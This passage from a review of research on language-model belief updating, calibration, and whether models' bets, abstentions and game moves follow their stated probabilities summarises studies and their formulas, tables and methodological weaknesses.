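Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured likelihoods without asking the model to state them. They tested base models, which assign a probability to any text that might come next, so a researcher can compute the prior, the likelihood and the posterior in the same way.

In their novelist category, the prior is the probability that the model continues "My favourite author is" with "Jane Austen" rather than "William Shakespeare". For the likelihood, the text names the author first, and the researchers measure the probability that the speaker then says they like social observers. For the posterior, the text states that preference first, and the researchers measure the probability of the author's name. Each measurement uses a fresh run of the model, so earlier answers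 can't influence it.

There is no complete list of possible authors, so the researchers compare two at a time. For authors c₁ and c₂ and evidence x,

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

If the model follows Bayes' rule, the observed update equals the expected one. Suppose the odds between Austen and Shakespeare start out even, and the evidence is four times as probable after "Jane Austen" as after Shakespeare's name. The odds should move to 4 to 1 in Austen's favor. If they move only to 2 to 1, the observed update is half the expected one, because log 2 is half of log 4.

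The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates over a whole dataset. The update gradient is the slope of observed against expected updates, and perfect updating would give a slope of 1. GPT-4o generated the dataset, which has ten categories and yields 6,460 comparisons per model. For each of five model families, the table gives the smallest and largest models that Imran and colleagues list.

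| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Update gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
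| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

Larger models had higher BCCs, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters across all the models tested. The BCC also rose with scores on all six capability benchmarks that Imran and colleagues examined, and the link was statistically significant for four of them: BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. It was not significant for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, or for MuSR, which tests reasoning over several steps.

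This is some evidence that a static test can predict coherent updating. But the benchmarks measure how often a model is right, so we can't conclude from this result that calibration predicts coherent updating. Size is also a confounder. Larger models tend to do better on benchmarks and update more coherently, so the two would be correlated even if benchmark scores didn't predict updating among models of equal size. Imran and colleagues tested whether the BCC rises as a single model trains for longer, and found a positive trend that was not significant.

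Every model updated too little. Even the largest Qwen model's gradient was below a half, and about a quarter of its updates went in the wrong direction. A model can get a high BCC even if its updates are too small, because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose a model always moved exactly 0.457 times as far as it should, matching the larger Llama model's gradient. Its BCC would be 1, but in the diabetes example it would go from 0.35 to only 0.47 when its own likelihoods required 0.62.

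Imran and colleagues don't know why the updates were too small. The gradient was lower where the evidence text was less probable, and their evidence was far less probable than the names it bore on, so they suspect the evidence is the cause. They also caution that the probability of a text may not be a belief that guides action. A base model predicting which author an imaginary speaker will name is predicting a sentence and need not have any view about the world.

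The two studies found different relationships between model size and coherence. In the diabetes test, the most coherent model was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three open models. One possible reason for the difference is that Pal and colleagues measured errors, while Imran and colleagues measured a correlation. Two probabilities that both stay near 0.5 can't be far apart, so a model that is never confident gets a small squared error even if its updates have nothing to do with the evidence. A more confident model can make larger errors. Imran and colleagues give much the same explanation for an earlier result by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. Another possible reason is that Pal and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, while Imran and colleagues tested only models without instruction tuning, none with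 more than about 15 billion parameters. These two studies can't establish whether instruction tuning weakens the link with size or the error measure hides it.

### Beliefs that drift without evidence

A coherent forecaster can't expect its own probability to go up. If it did, it would already have reason to raise that probability. In the clinic example, the model predicts that 41% of patients will test positive, which would raise its probability to 0.68, and 59% will test negative, which would lower it to 0.12. The weighted average is 0.41 × 0.68 + 0.59 × 0.12 ≈ 0.35, which is the probability before the test. A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a martingale, and Dawid's theorem about coherent forecasters rests on the same idea. The property is useful for testing coherence because checking it requires neither likelihoods nor an answer key.

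Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied it to multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly in a single reply, one letter per line. Before each letter, they recorded the probability of every option, then averaged these probabilities over many replies.

The model receives no new information about the question, only its own earlier answers, so its probabilities shouldn't change on average. Suppose it starts with 0.70 on option C. About 70% of its replies will begin with C, and the probability of C might then rise to 0.76. In the other 30%, it might fall to 0.56. Both changes are allowed because the average is still 0.70. If the average moves to 0.60, the model could not coherently have started at 0.70.

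For Llama 3.1 8B on a commonsense question, the average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a short period of instability before the model reaches a stable belief. They acknowledge that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. Their work builds on Falck and colleagues (2024), who found violations of the martingale property in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

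The finding is also relevant to the diabetes test, because the model's first answer, T or F, was still in the conversation when it received the remaining measurements and answered again. Part of the change from prior to posterior may therefore have been a reaction to that first answer.

Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. One was to ask the question normally several times, in separate runs, and put those answers into the prompt as "seeds". Five seeds were enough to suppress most of the early drift. The other was further training with what they call a self-consistency loss:

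L = average over k₁ < k₂ of H(p^(k₂), p^(k₁))

Here p^(k) is the model's average prediction for its kth answer from now, estimated by generating several continuations. H is the cross-entropy, a penalty for the distance between two distributions. In practice, k₁ runs from 1 to 5 and k₂ is at most 6. Training holds the later prediction fixed and adjusts the earlier one to match it, so the model learns to give immediately the probabilities it would otherwise reach only after several answers. Kim and colleagues prove that if the predictions at all positions are within ε of each other (by a standard measure of the difference between distributions), the remaining predictable drift is at most a constant times √ε.

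After training on commonsense questions, both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B drifted much less on 50 questions from three benchmarks. However, the loss trains the model to match its own later prediction, not the correct answer. If the model would end up confident in a wrong answer, the training teaches it to reach that answer sooner.

Since this training targets coherence alone, it gives an unusually direct check on whether coherence brings calibration with it. Kim and colleagues report these values of the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B:

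| How they obtained the probabilities | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| After training, one seed | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| After training, five seeds | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

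On all three benchmarks, the trained model with five seeds was better calibrated than the original model asked directly, and its accuracy stayed within about a percentage point. With one seed, it was worse calibrated on two of the three. Kim and colleagues conclude that internal consistency doesn't guarantee good calibration. The clearest example is CommonsenseQA, where adding seeds to the original model reduced its drift but raised its calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197.

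The method may create some of the drift it measures. Llama got 78% of the CommonsenseQA questions right when asked directly but only 50% when told to write a list of answers without seeds. A prompt that lowers accuracy this much has probably disturbed the model's probabilities as well, and the change in later answers may partly be a recovery from that disturbance.

A simpler check is to ask the same question in separate conversations and look for contradictions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) did this with questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a changed answer. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but "model organisms", which researchers train to have a trait they want to study, often did, on topics such as introspection and AI safety. This is encouraging about current frontier models, but a model that gives consistent answers may still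 respond badly to new evidence.

### Evidence that arrives over many turns

The diabetes test has a single update. In longer conversations, evidence arrives over several turns, and each update starts from the result of the previous one. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tracks a model's beliefs as this evidence accumulates.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the BCC to repeated games, in which players must work out hidden information from what happens in each round. It compared models' stated beliefs with beliefs read from their internal states. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. Updating got worse as play went on. For Llama 3.1 70B, the internal updates were about the right size at first but later became too small. A test with one round of evidence would therefore have overestimated how well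 this model updates in a long game.

Results were worse in poker. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, had Llama 3.1 70B play two-player poker and collected 1,084 of its beliefs about the opponent's hand. They calculated two reference answers for each belief, one using only the cards and one that also applied Bayes' rule to the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the answer that ignored the opponent's actions. The difference was small but clear, at 0.014 on a scale where 0 means two distributions are identical (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.017).

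The model changed its beliefs in response to the opponent's actions, but by three to six times as much as it should have. The correlation between its updates and the correct ones was only about 0.06, so its updates were roughly the same size whether the evidence was strong or weak. It also gave the opponent a 17% chance of holding a "trash" hand, when the reference answer was 66%.

Ilanyan and Jain's standard differs from the one in the diabetes test because they calculate the correct update from a fixed assumption about how the opponent plays, without using the model's own likelihoods. A model with a different view of the opponent could update coherently and still disagree with the reference, which might account for some of the low correlation. This is a less convincing explanation for the trash hands, since how often players are dealt bad cards depends on the deck.

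Some researchers test models without using probabilities. *AGM-Bench* tests them against the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The theory sets out rules, called postulates, for how a rational agent should change its beliefs after learning something new. As *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out, it covers only full belief, in which an agent either believes a statement or doesn't.

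Suppose someone believes that the library opens on Saturdays, that Ana works whenever it opens, and that the library's car park is free. They then learn that Ana doesn't work on Saturdays. The Success postulate requires them to accept the new fact. Consistency requires them to give up one of the first two beliefs, because those can't both be true if Ana doesn't work on Saturdays. Preservation, as the benchmark uses the term, requires them to keep their belief about the car park, which has nothing to do with Ana. If they had instead learned only that the library closes at five, Inclusion would forbid them to add any belief that doesn't follow from this and their old beliefs, such as that the library is short of money. Extensionality requires them to make the same revision however the new fact is worded, as *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) explains.

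AGM-Bench tests seven language models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. All seven usually accepted the new information and kept their beliefs consistent, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. When given several revisions in a row, the models kept using information that a later statement had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. In the library example, a model might keep scheduling Ana for Saturdays and drop the belief that parking is free.

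Two of the seven models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were trained to reason step by step. They did better than the standard chat models on a single revision, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated. A ranking based on a single revision could therefore favour the models that deteriorate most over a long conversation.

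## Testing whether a model's bets follow its beliefs

A model that updates its beliefs badly may still act in line with them. Betting is a convenient way to check, because a probability, a price and a stated goal together determine the best bet. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who interpreted degrees of belief through betting. Someone who wants only to make money and buys a Yes ticket at 45.4 cents is treating the chance of Yes as at least 45.4%, whatever probability they state.

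### The best bet for a given belief

Pal and colleagues gave each model $100 and asked it to maximise either linear or logarithmic utility. Let p be the model's probability of Yes, and m the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is Yes.

With linear utility, the model should maximize expected profit. A stake of x dollars on Yes buys x/m tickets, each worth p dollars by the model's estimate, so the expected profit is x(p − m)/m. The same stake on No has an expected profit of x(m − p)/(1 − m). At most one of these is positive, and it grows with the stake. The model should therefore put all $100 on the side the market underprices: Yes if p is above m, No if p is below it. With a belief of 0.60 and a price of 0.454, $100 on Yes has an expected profit of about $32.

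Betting everything is reckless if the bets keep coming. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, point out that the probability of bankruptcy approaches 1 over many such gambles. Logarithmic utility avoids this because the logarithm of the bettor's capital falls without limit as the capital approaches zero. If the model stakes a fraction f of its capital on Yes, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + f(1 − m)/m and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The expected utility, leaving out a constant, is

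p × log(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope in f is zero:

p(1 − m) / (m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (p − m) / (1 − m) on Yes, if p is above m

f = (m − p) / m on No, if p is below m

The No formula is the Yes formula with p and m replaced by 1 − p and 1 − m. Bettors call this rule the Kelly criterion. Pal and colleagues' prompt illustrates it with a belief of p = 0.554 and a price of m = 0.454. The stake on Yes is 0.100 / 0.546 = 0.183 of the capital, or $18.30 of $100. The $100 becomes $122 if the event happens and $81.70 if it doesn't.

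Both kinds of utility favour the same side for any given belief. They differ only in how much to stake.

### The coin-toss control

A model might bet against its belief because it can't work out the best bet. As a control, Pal and colleagues had the models bet on whether a fair coin would land heads, at a price of 0.25 or 0.75. The best bet is on heads when the price is 0.25 and on tails when it is 0.75, with a stake of $100 under linear utility or $33.3 under logarithmic utility.

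The measure is the distance in dollars between each model's bet and the best one. The maximum is $200, because a $100 bet on the wrong side is $200 away from a $100 bet on the right side.

| Model | Linear, price 0.25 | Linear, price 0.75 | Log, price 0.25 | Log, price 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and both Gemini models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 0 | 17 | 18 |
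| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 40 | 33 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 200 | 50 | 24 | 94 |

Every model except Gemma chose the right side all four times. Gemma chose the wrong side twice, once betting its whole $100, so its bets on harder questions are weak evidence of its beliefs. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain any mismatch between bets and beliefs for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models.

The coin-toss prompt seems to contain a mistake in one of its two worked examples, both of which use a price of 0.25. For a belief of 0.35, it gives a bet of $13.3 on Yes, which is correct, since 0.10 / 0.75 = 0.133. For a belief of 0.15, it gives $13.3 on No, but the correct fraction is (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.25 = 0.40, or $40. The error probably comes from dividing by 1 − m instead of m.

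This affects the size of the stake but not the side, because No is the right side for a belief of 0.15 either way. It also seems to have had little effect on the results. A model that copied the faulty rule at a price of 0.75 would have staked 0.25 / 0.25, its entire $100, on tails and missed the best bet by about $67. No model did that, although GPT-4o mini's larger error at that price may be partly due to the example.

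### Bets on 366 open questions

For the main test, Pal and colleagues used 366 Metaculus questions, each with at least 100 forecasters. They first obtained the model's probability for each question, using both token probabilities and stated probabilities, without showing it the market's probability. Then they gave the model the market price and $100 to bet, and compared its bet with the best bet based on its earlier probability.

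The researchers compared each model's bets with two baselines that ignore the model's beliefs. One never bets, and the other bets as if every event had a 50% chance. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bets for their own beliefs than both baselines were, whichever way the researchers measured belief.

This result may be less damning than it sounds, because the distance doesn't separate betting on the wrong side from staking the wrong amount. Suppose the best bet is $18.3 on Yes and a model stakes $60 on Yes. The model chose the right side but is $41.7 away from the best bet, while staking nothing would be only $18.3 away. The no-bet baseline is easier to interpret under linear utility, because the best bet is always $100 on one side and not betting is therefore always $100 away. A model that stakes everything is either $0 or $200 away, so on average it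 beats the baseline only if it picks the side it believes in more than half the time.

Pal and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model bet on the side its belief favoured, regardless of the stake. No model did so more than 79% of the time under any combination of utility and belief measure. The GPT models bet against their own beliefs in most cases, which is worse than chance.

The bets were not random, though, since each model chose the same side under linear and logarithmic utility about 85–90% of the time (Pal and colleagues call this figure a correlation but report it as a percentage). If each model had a settled choice on every question and departed from it at random, independently in each test, a departure rate of about 5–8% would produce that much agreement. Such slips are too rare to explain the mismatch between bets and beliefs, which was at least 21%. Pal and colleagues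 conclude that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with the models' elicited beliefs.

### Problems with the betting prompt

Another explanation is that something in the prompt pushes models to bet on the same side each time. The coin-toss prompt has examples of both a Yes bet and a No bet, but the market prompt that Pal and colleagues print has only the $18.3 bet on Yes. If a model imitated that example and always bet Yes, regardless of its beliefs, its bets would be 100% consistent with each other. They would match its beliefs only on questions where it thought Yes was more likely than the market did. If those made up 40% of the questions, the model would bet against its beliefs 60% of the time, much like the GPT models.

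The example's belief is also exactly ten points above the real market price, which could raise the model's estimate as well as influence which side it bets on. A researcher can easily test for this by using a No example in half the prompts, or reversing the wording of the question, and seeing whether the bets change accordingly.

The price is a more obvious suspect. The models didn't see it when they gave their beliefs, and they did when they bet. A price built from the views of a hundred or more forecasters is evidence, and a sensible model might move towards it. Suppose the model keeps a weight λ on its own belief and gives the rest to the price. Its new belief is

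p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m, so p′ − m = λ(p − m)

As long as λ is above zero, p′ is on the same side of the price as p, and the logarithmic stake shrinks to λ times its original size. For example, a model that moves halfway from its belief of 0.60 to the price of 0.454 ends up at 0.527 and should stake $13.4 on Yes instead of $26.7. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this equivalence to justify "fractional Kelly", the common practice of staking a fraction of the recommended amount. They read that fraction as the bettor's confidence in their own belief relative to the market's.

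So deferring to the price can account for some of the distance under logarithmic utility. Under linear utility it doesn't change the stake, and under neither can it change which side the model should bet on. But when a belief is close to the price, a small random error can push it to the other side. With λ at 0.2, the model ends up at 0.483, and a downward error of three percentage points would take it below the price of 0.454. Errors that are equally likely to go up or down can't bring the match rate below half, though, so they don't explain the GPT models' match rates.

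Pal and colleagues write that they told the models the market was fair and free of arbitrage. In the printed prompt, the payouts match the prices, but the market "is inefficient and may not reflect the true odds", which gives a model less reason to defer to the price. The prompt also requires a bet, so a model that has come to agree with the price must pick a side even though neither is better.

The most serious difficulty is that the model may bet on a different probability from the one it gave earlier, because the prompt instructs it to form its own estimate before betting. Suppose the model gave 0.60 when asked alone, then arrives at 0.40 in the betting conversation and stakes $11.9 on No. That bet is exactly right for 0.40, but the test counts it as a bet against a belief of 0.60. The model's belief would be unstable, since a market probability of 0.454 is a poor reason to drop from 0.60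 to 0.40, but its bet would still follow from its belief. Recording the second estimate alongside the bet would distinguish an unstable belief from a bet that doesn't follow the model's belief.

### Newer tests of belief against choice

Some later experiments avoid part of this problem. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for a probability five times, in a conversation that mentions no actions or payoffs, and takes the average as the model's belief, which reduces noise in the reference point. The researchers then present the decision in several forms, including bets, contracts and insurance, all built from the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a contract costs $100 and pays $400 if the event happens, so it is worth buying only if the probability is above 0.25. The abstract versions replace the sums of money with a statement that one mistake is three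 times worse than the other. Since the best choice is the same in every form, a model that chooses differently between them is reacting to the wording. The researchers also recompute the threshold from the rounded numbers in every finished prompt. This kind of check would have caught the $13.3 example.

Researchers can also infer a model's belief from its choices. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model make the same decision at a series of thresholds. If the model acts at every threshold up to 0.55 and refuses from 0.60 onwards, its choices imply a belief between the two. This measures the same thing as a bet, but it gives a probability to compare with the stated one, whereas a single bet shows only which side the model takes.

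The method is connected to the Brier score. Suppose a bettor assigns probability p to an event and can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The bettor buys at any price τ from 0 to 1 that is no higher than p. A losing ticket costs τ, and passing up a winning one forfeits 1 − τ. Averaged over all prices, the loss is p²/2 if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)²/2 if it does, which is half the squared error in each case. A model's Brier score is therefore twice the average loss it would incur by acting on its probabilities at every price. If the model doesn't act on them, the score doesn't measure the losses from its actual bets.

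With five pieces of information about a case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a single switching point in 95.5% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.4%. With fewer, both had one in every case. In these two models and GPT-5.5, stated and implied beliefs matched more closely than in Llama 4 or in Qwen 3.6 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 are newer than the seven models in Pal and colleagues' study, so the best current systems may also bet more consistently than those seven did. But the comparison of beliefs leaves out cases without a single switching point, and a case described by up to five features is much simpler than a question about AI companies' revenue in 2027.

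Whether a model's stated belief is in its context when it acts may matter as much as the model's generation. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports a strong link between the forecasts AI agents state and the trades they then make, stronger than the one economists have found in human investors. It attributes this to the stated forecast staying in the agent's context, where it directly shapes the next output. Pal and colleagues' betting prompt, by contrast, doesn't repeat the model's earlier probability. A developer might get consistent bets just by having the model write down its estimate first, though that consistency would be little evidence that the estimate is stable.

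### Belief and move in a single reply

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had models give a belief and a move in the same reply, which removed the gap between the two. The models played Regent Chess, a game Joshi designed. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, which starts as the king. From the fourth turn on, a player may secretly transfer the role to another piece, and may do so again after 15 more moves. The software logs every transfer, so Joshi could check afterwards where the Regent had been at any point.

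On each turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares where it thought the opponent's Regent might be. It gave each square a probability and assigned the remainder to all other pieces. The opponent was always the same simple program. Joshi ran the full set of tests only on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, over 80 games.

When that model captured a piece to which it had given a high probability of being the Regent (about 0.5 or more), it was almost always wrong. In the original batch of games, none of 22 such captures took the Regent, and in a second batch run as a replication, one of 40 did. The model's Brier score over all its captures was 0.1445, against 0.0203 for a forecaster that spreads its probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. Nearly all of the difference came from the confident captures. Joshi also counted confident captures for four other configurations:

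| Model | Correct confident captures | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 4,096-token limit | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 16,384-token limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

The samples are too small to rank the models in the middle. The captures were consistent with the models' beliefs, though the beliefs were bad. A player who thinks a piece is probably the Regent should take it, because taking the Regent wins the game. Joshi makes the same distinction, noting that Pal and colleagues test whether an action fits a belief, whereas the capture test measures whether the belief is calibrated when the model acts.

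To test consistency, Joshi looked at 91 captures that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made on turns when it had named at least two possible squares. The captured piece stood on one of the named squares in 24 cases, or 26.4%, compared with 29.2% expected by chance. The squares the model named therefore seem to have had no bearing on what it captured.

This is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than a bet that contradicts the model's stated belief. Chess players capture pieces for many reasons, and the suspected Regent may be out of reach. There is also no formula for the best move given a stated belief, as there is for the best bet. A stronger test would count the turns on which the model could have captured the piece it most suspected but made a different move.

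The task may also be close to impossible. Once the rules no longer revealed the answer, no predictor Joshi tried reliably did better than assigning equal probability to every option, not even a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. Joshi replies fairly that a hard question calls for low confidence, and a calibrated model would have made very few confident captures. The choice of model is a larger problem. Joshi tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which ranked as the worst calibrated of fifteen models on another benchmark, ConfidenceBench, so its failures here can't show how a model with good static calibration would behave.

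In one game the model put the probability of the Regent being on two squares at 70% and 20%, and on a third at zero. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the Regent. A test that scored only results would have counted this as a success. The study also gives a small reason for caution about static tests, since 89.3% of the same model's replies contained a valid move and a valid set of probabilities on isolated positions, but only 60.9% did during real games.

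Okcu and colleagues tracked beliefs and choices even more closely, checking which action an agent preferred and what it reported about its surroundings as it reasoned. The preferred action changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the agent's six reports about its current state becoming right or wrong. Of the 161 changes from the best action to a worse one, 66 happened while all six reports stayed correct. Many of the bad choices therefore had a cause other than a misunderstanding of the situation.

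### Why profit is a poor substitute

Several benchmarks from 2026 let models trade and score them by their returns. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade real money on live markets instead of just reporting probabilities. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that six frontier models started with $10,000 each and all lost between 16% and 31% of it over 57 days. These losses don't show that the models bet against their beliefs. Grady and colleagues show that even a bettor who follows the Kelly criterion perfectly makes money in the long run only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, so a model could bet according to its beliefs and still lose money.

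*Beyond Forecasting* replayed one set of archived forecasts under different staking rules. Staking a flat $10 on every forecast that implied an advantage over the market lost 10.7% of the money staked. Staking in proportion to that advantage, which follows the beliefs more closely, lost 55.5%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5, and the proportional rule put the most money on the forecasts that were most confidently wrong. A rule that screened the forecasts and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount made 15.9%, but on only 42 trades. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) similarly warns that Kelly stakes treat the forecaster's disagreement with the market as if it were a true advantage.

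The size of a model's bet can still reflect its belief. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet an invented currency on whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. About 99% of bets of 40,000 coins or more were correct, while small bets were correct much less often. Bet size therefore tracked accuracy, but the study can't show that it tracked belief because the models' probabilities weren't elicited separately.

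In KellyBench, five models each bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times, building their own statistical models to estimate the probabilities. All five lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts worse than the bookmakers', but when they read what the models did, they also found a wide gap between plans and bets. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking, yet in 9 of the 25 runs the bets followed neither Kelly nor any other principled rule for stakes, and in 7 the model wrote code for Kelly stakes and never ran it when betting. One Kimi run had a correct Kelly function but ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

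Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly showed a subtler version of the problem. It judged that its statistical model's apparent advantage on a Burnley match was implausible, but bet anyway because that was the method it was using. The prompt had told it to follow a rule-based strategy and ignore intuition, so it was following instructions when it went against its own judgement. In one run, by contrast, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it had no advantage over the market and cut its stakes to pennies for the rest of the season.

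## Testing when a model answers, abstains, searches or changes its mind

In ordinary use, a language model has to decide whether to answer a question, whether to look something up first, and whether to stand by its answer if the user objects. If the model acts in line with its beliefs, its confidence should guide these decisions. Researchers can calculate the right decision only when the gains and losses are explicit, as they were in the betting tests, so they judge searching and backing down by a looser standard.

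### Answering or abstaining

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave language models an exam with negative marking. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstaining earns nothing. If c is the model's confidence in its answer, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × L

This is at least zero, and answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining, when

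c ≥ L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. The threshold rises to 90.9% at a penalty of 10 and 99.0% at a penalty of 100.

Wang and colleagues call this test RiskEval. The prompt states the penalty and asks for an answer and a confidence level, but the model has to work out the threshold itself. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 100 on ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used questions from GSM8K (grade-school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and the much harder Humanity's Last Exam.

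They measured consistency in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the best decision given the model's stated confidence. Regret is the expected score that the model gives up by deciding otherwise. Suppose a model is 70% confident and answers when the penalty is 10. Its expected score is 0.70 − 0.30 × 10 = −2.30, so it would have done 2.30 points better by abstaining. Dividing by 1 + L, which is 11, gives a normalised regret of 0.209. This is also the distance from 0.70 to the threshold of 0.909, and the two are always equal when the decision is wrong:

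normalised regret = |c − L / (1 + L)| if the decision is wrong, 0 if it is right

Policy consistency penalises small and large errors equally, but normalised regret penalises small errors less. For example, a model that answers every question at 90% confidence when the threshold for answering is 90.9% has a policy consistency of 0 but a normalised regret of 0.009.

The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, because a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, policy consistency ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at penalties of 10 and above.

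The ten models' normalised utility on Humanity's Last Exam was correspondingly low, between −0.52 and −0.86 at the higher penalties. Wang and colleagues calculate this measure by dividing the average score by 1 + L. For a model that answers everything, it equals accuracy minus the threshold, so a model with 10% accuracy at a penalty of 10 gets 0.10 − 0.909 = −0.809. The researchers then applied the threshold rule themselves, changing every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold to an abstention. This raised normalised utility by 0.31 to 0.69, depending on the model.

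That is a large gain, but every model still had a negative score after the correction. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than any of the models. The rule could not do better because the models' stated confidence was so inaccurate, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.47 and 0.85. Much of the gain came from answering fewer questions.

GPQA Diamond provides a better example of a model failing to act on good confidence estimates. At the higher penalties, GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.089, yet only 16% of its decisions matched its stated confidence. Applying the rule raised its normalised utility from −0.181 to 0.007. The model's confidence was therefore good enough to avoid the losses, but using it scored barely higher than always abstaining would have.

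On the easy GSM8K problems, by contrast, following the rule could do slight harm. GPT-5 nano was much less confident than its results justified, and at high penalties it went against its stated confidence 98% of the time by answering anyway. Following the rule lowered its normalised utility from 0.005 to 0.002. Like the clinic model that treated only the patients with positive tests, it did better by ignoring its stated probability.

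A model can also get perfect policy consistency and no regret when most of its answers are wrong, if it always states 100% confidence and always answers. This is because a model that confident should answer whatever the penalty. High penalties make the problem worse. At a threshold of 0.990, a model that states its confidence in steps of five percentage points has to state 100% to justify answering.

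### Why models rarely abstain

To test whether the models simply needed to be told to use their confidence, Wang and colleagues instructed them to use it when deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. This barely changed abstention rates or policy consistency. They conclude that models have a deep tendency to answer, which a simple change to the prompt can't easily override.

Their prompts allow other explanations. Both versions also tell the model to "provide your best answer", which encourages it to answer. Both mention the answer before the confidence, so a model that follows this order answers before it states its confidence. The model also has to convert the penalty into a confidence threshold. A control like the coin toss in the betting study, in which the prompt supplied both the confidence and the penalty, would show whether models can do this.

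*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, with prompts that stated a confidence threshold, so the model didn't have to work one out. In 1,000 trials without a stated threshold, the model's confidence predicted whether it would abstain, but it generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. That would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost 0.63 points. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model abstained more often as the threshold rose. At least one model can therefore use its confidence to decide when to abstain, which makes it more likely that some of the failures in RiskEval come from working out the threshold.

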